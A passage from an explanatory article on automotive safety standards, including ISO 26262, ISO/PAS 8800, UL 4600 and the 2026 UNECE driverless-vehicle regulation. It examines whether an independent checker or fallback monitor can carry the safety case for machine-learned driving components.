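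Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't close the gap they found in ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component.

The other two standards concern the automated vehicle as a whole. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. It developed from an earlier ISO report that called for automated cars to detect when they are no longer performing normally and switch to a reduced mode of driving. A checker and fallback controller can do both, but so can other designs. UL 4600, an American standard whose main author was Philip Koopman, requires a safety case for the complete vehicle and an assessment of that case by independent reviewers. It doesn't prescribe an architecture, so a manufacturer that relies on a checker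 has to justify the checker's coverage and independence in the safety case.

### Should a checker get this much credit?

Salay and Czarnecki support using checkers for learned components under ISO 26262. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), they review the standard's methods for detecting software errors, which include range checks, plausibility checks and an "external monitoring facility". These methods generally work as well for learned components as for conventional code. Koopman and Wagner's doer/checker argument leads to the same conclusion. The advantage of this position is that it replaces a requirement nobody knows how to meet, ASIL D for a large network, with one that engineers regularly meet for small programs.

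Jackson and colleagues object that complex perception makes even a monitor hard to verify, so they designed certified control. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) also lists the feasibility of the monitor as a design challenge. Its example monitors range from a comparison of two distance measurements to a full set of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules. An ASIL D argument is much more plausible for the distance comparison, but that monitor prevents far fewer kinds of crash.

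Schildbach doubts that redundant software offers reliable protection, because separate teams tend to make the same errors. This objection applies most strongly to two complex driving systems that split an ASIL D requirement into one ASIL B requirement each, and less to a short program that does a different job and that engineers can verify directly.

Whether the checker can carry the safety case depends largely on how ambitious the claim is. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers an argument that a monitor makes it safe to use an AI component, or at least that it improves safety overall. Crash statistics or simulations can support the second claim even if the checker misses some obstacles. To meet an ASIL D requirement alone, the checker must work in all conditions in which the car may drive. The lidar detector in Perception Simplex comes closest, but only in clear air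 and for obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

### Where the rules stood in December 2026

None of these standards requires a car to have an independent checker. ISO 26262 comes closest. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) found that the first edition highly recommends independent parallel redundancy for handling software errors at ASIL D. However, developers can use an alternative to a highly recommended method if they justify it, and the redundant part doesn't have to be a checker.

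The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains in force while ISO works on a third. The comment period for the second working draft of Part 9 closed on 3 March 2026, according to ISO's project record, and the scope still includes decomposition and excludes nominal performance. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027 at the earliest. ISO has also marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision after completing a review in February 2026.

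ISO/IEC TS 22440, a more general specification for AI in safety-related systems, is also unfinished. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, the first part covers both AI inside a safety function and non-AI safety functions that keep an AI system safe. The second case is the doer/checker idea, so the specification would recognise it as one option among several. Its forerunner, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), already lists supervision with constraints, redundancy and diversity as possible measures.

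Engineers outside the car industry use similar designs. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system with an independent monitor and a supervisor that can override it. The supervisor represents human operators in a control room, but a driverless car has to make the same decision in a fraction of a second.

The United Nations' rules for automated driving are further along. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle-regulation forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that are party to the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of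 them do so.

The forum also approved a parallel set of global technical rules. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary from the UN commission that hosts the forum, lists what manufacturers must provide: a safety management system, a safety case, simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring after the cars go into service. The list does not include an independent checker. A UNECE amendment from June covers how manufacturers describe the system's response to failures, which may involve fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems or switching off automated functions. A manufacturer could therefore build its safety case around a checker, or try to convince the authorities that a single learned system is safe enough without one.
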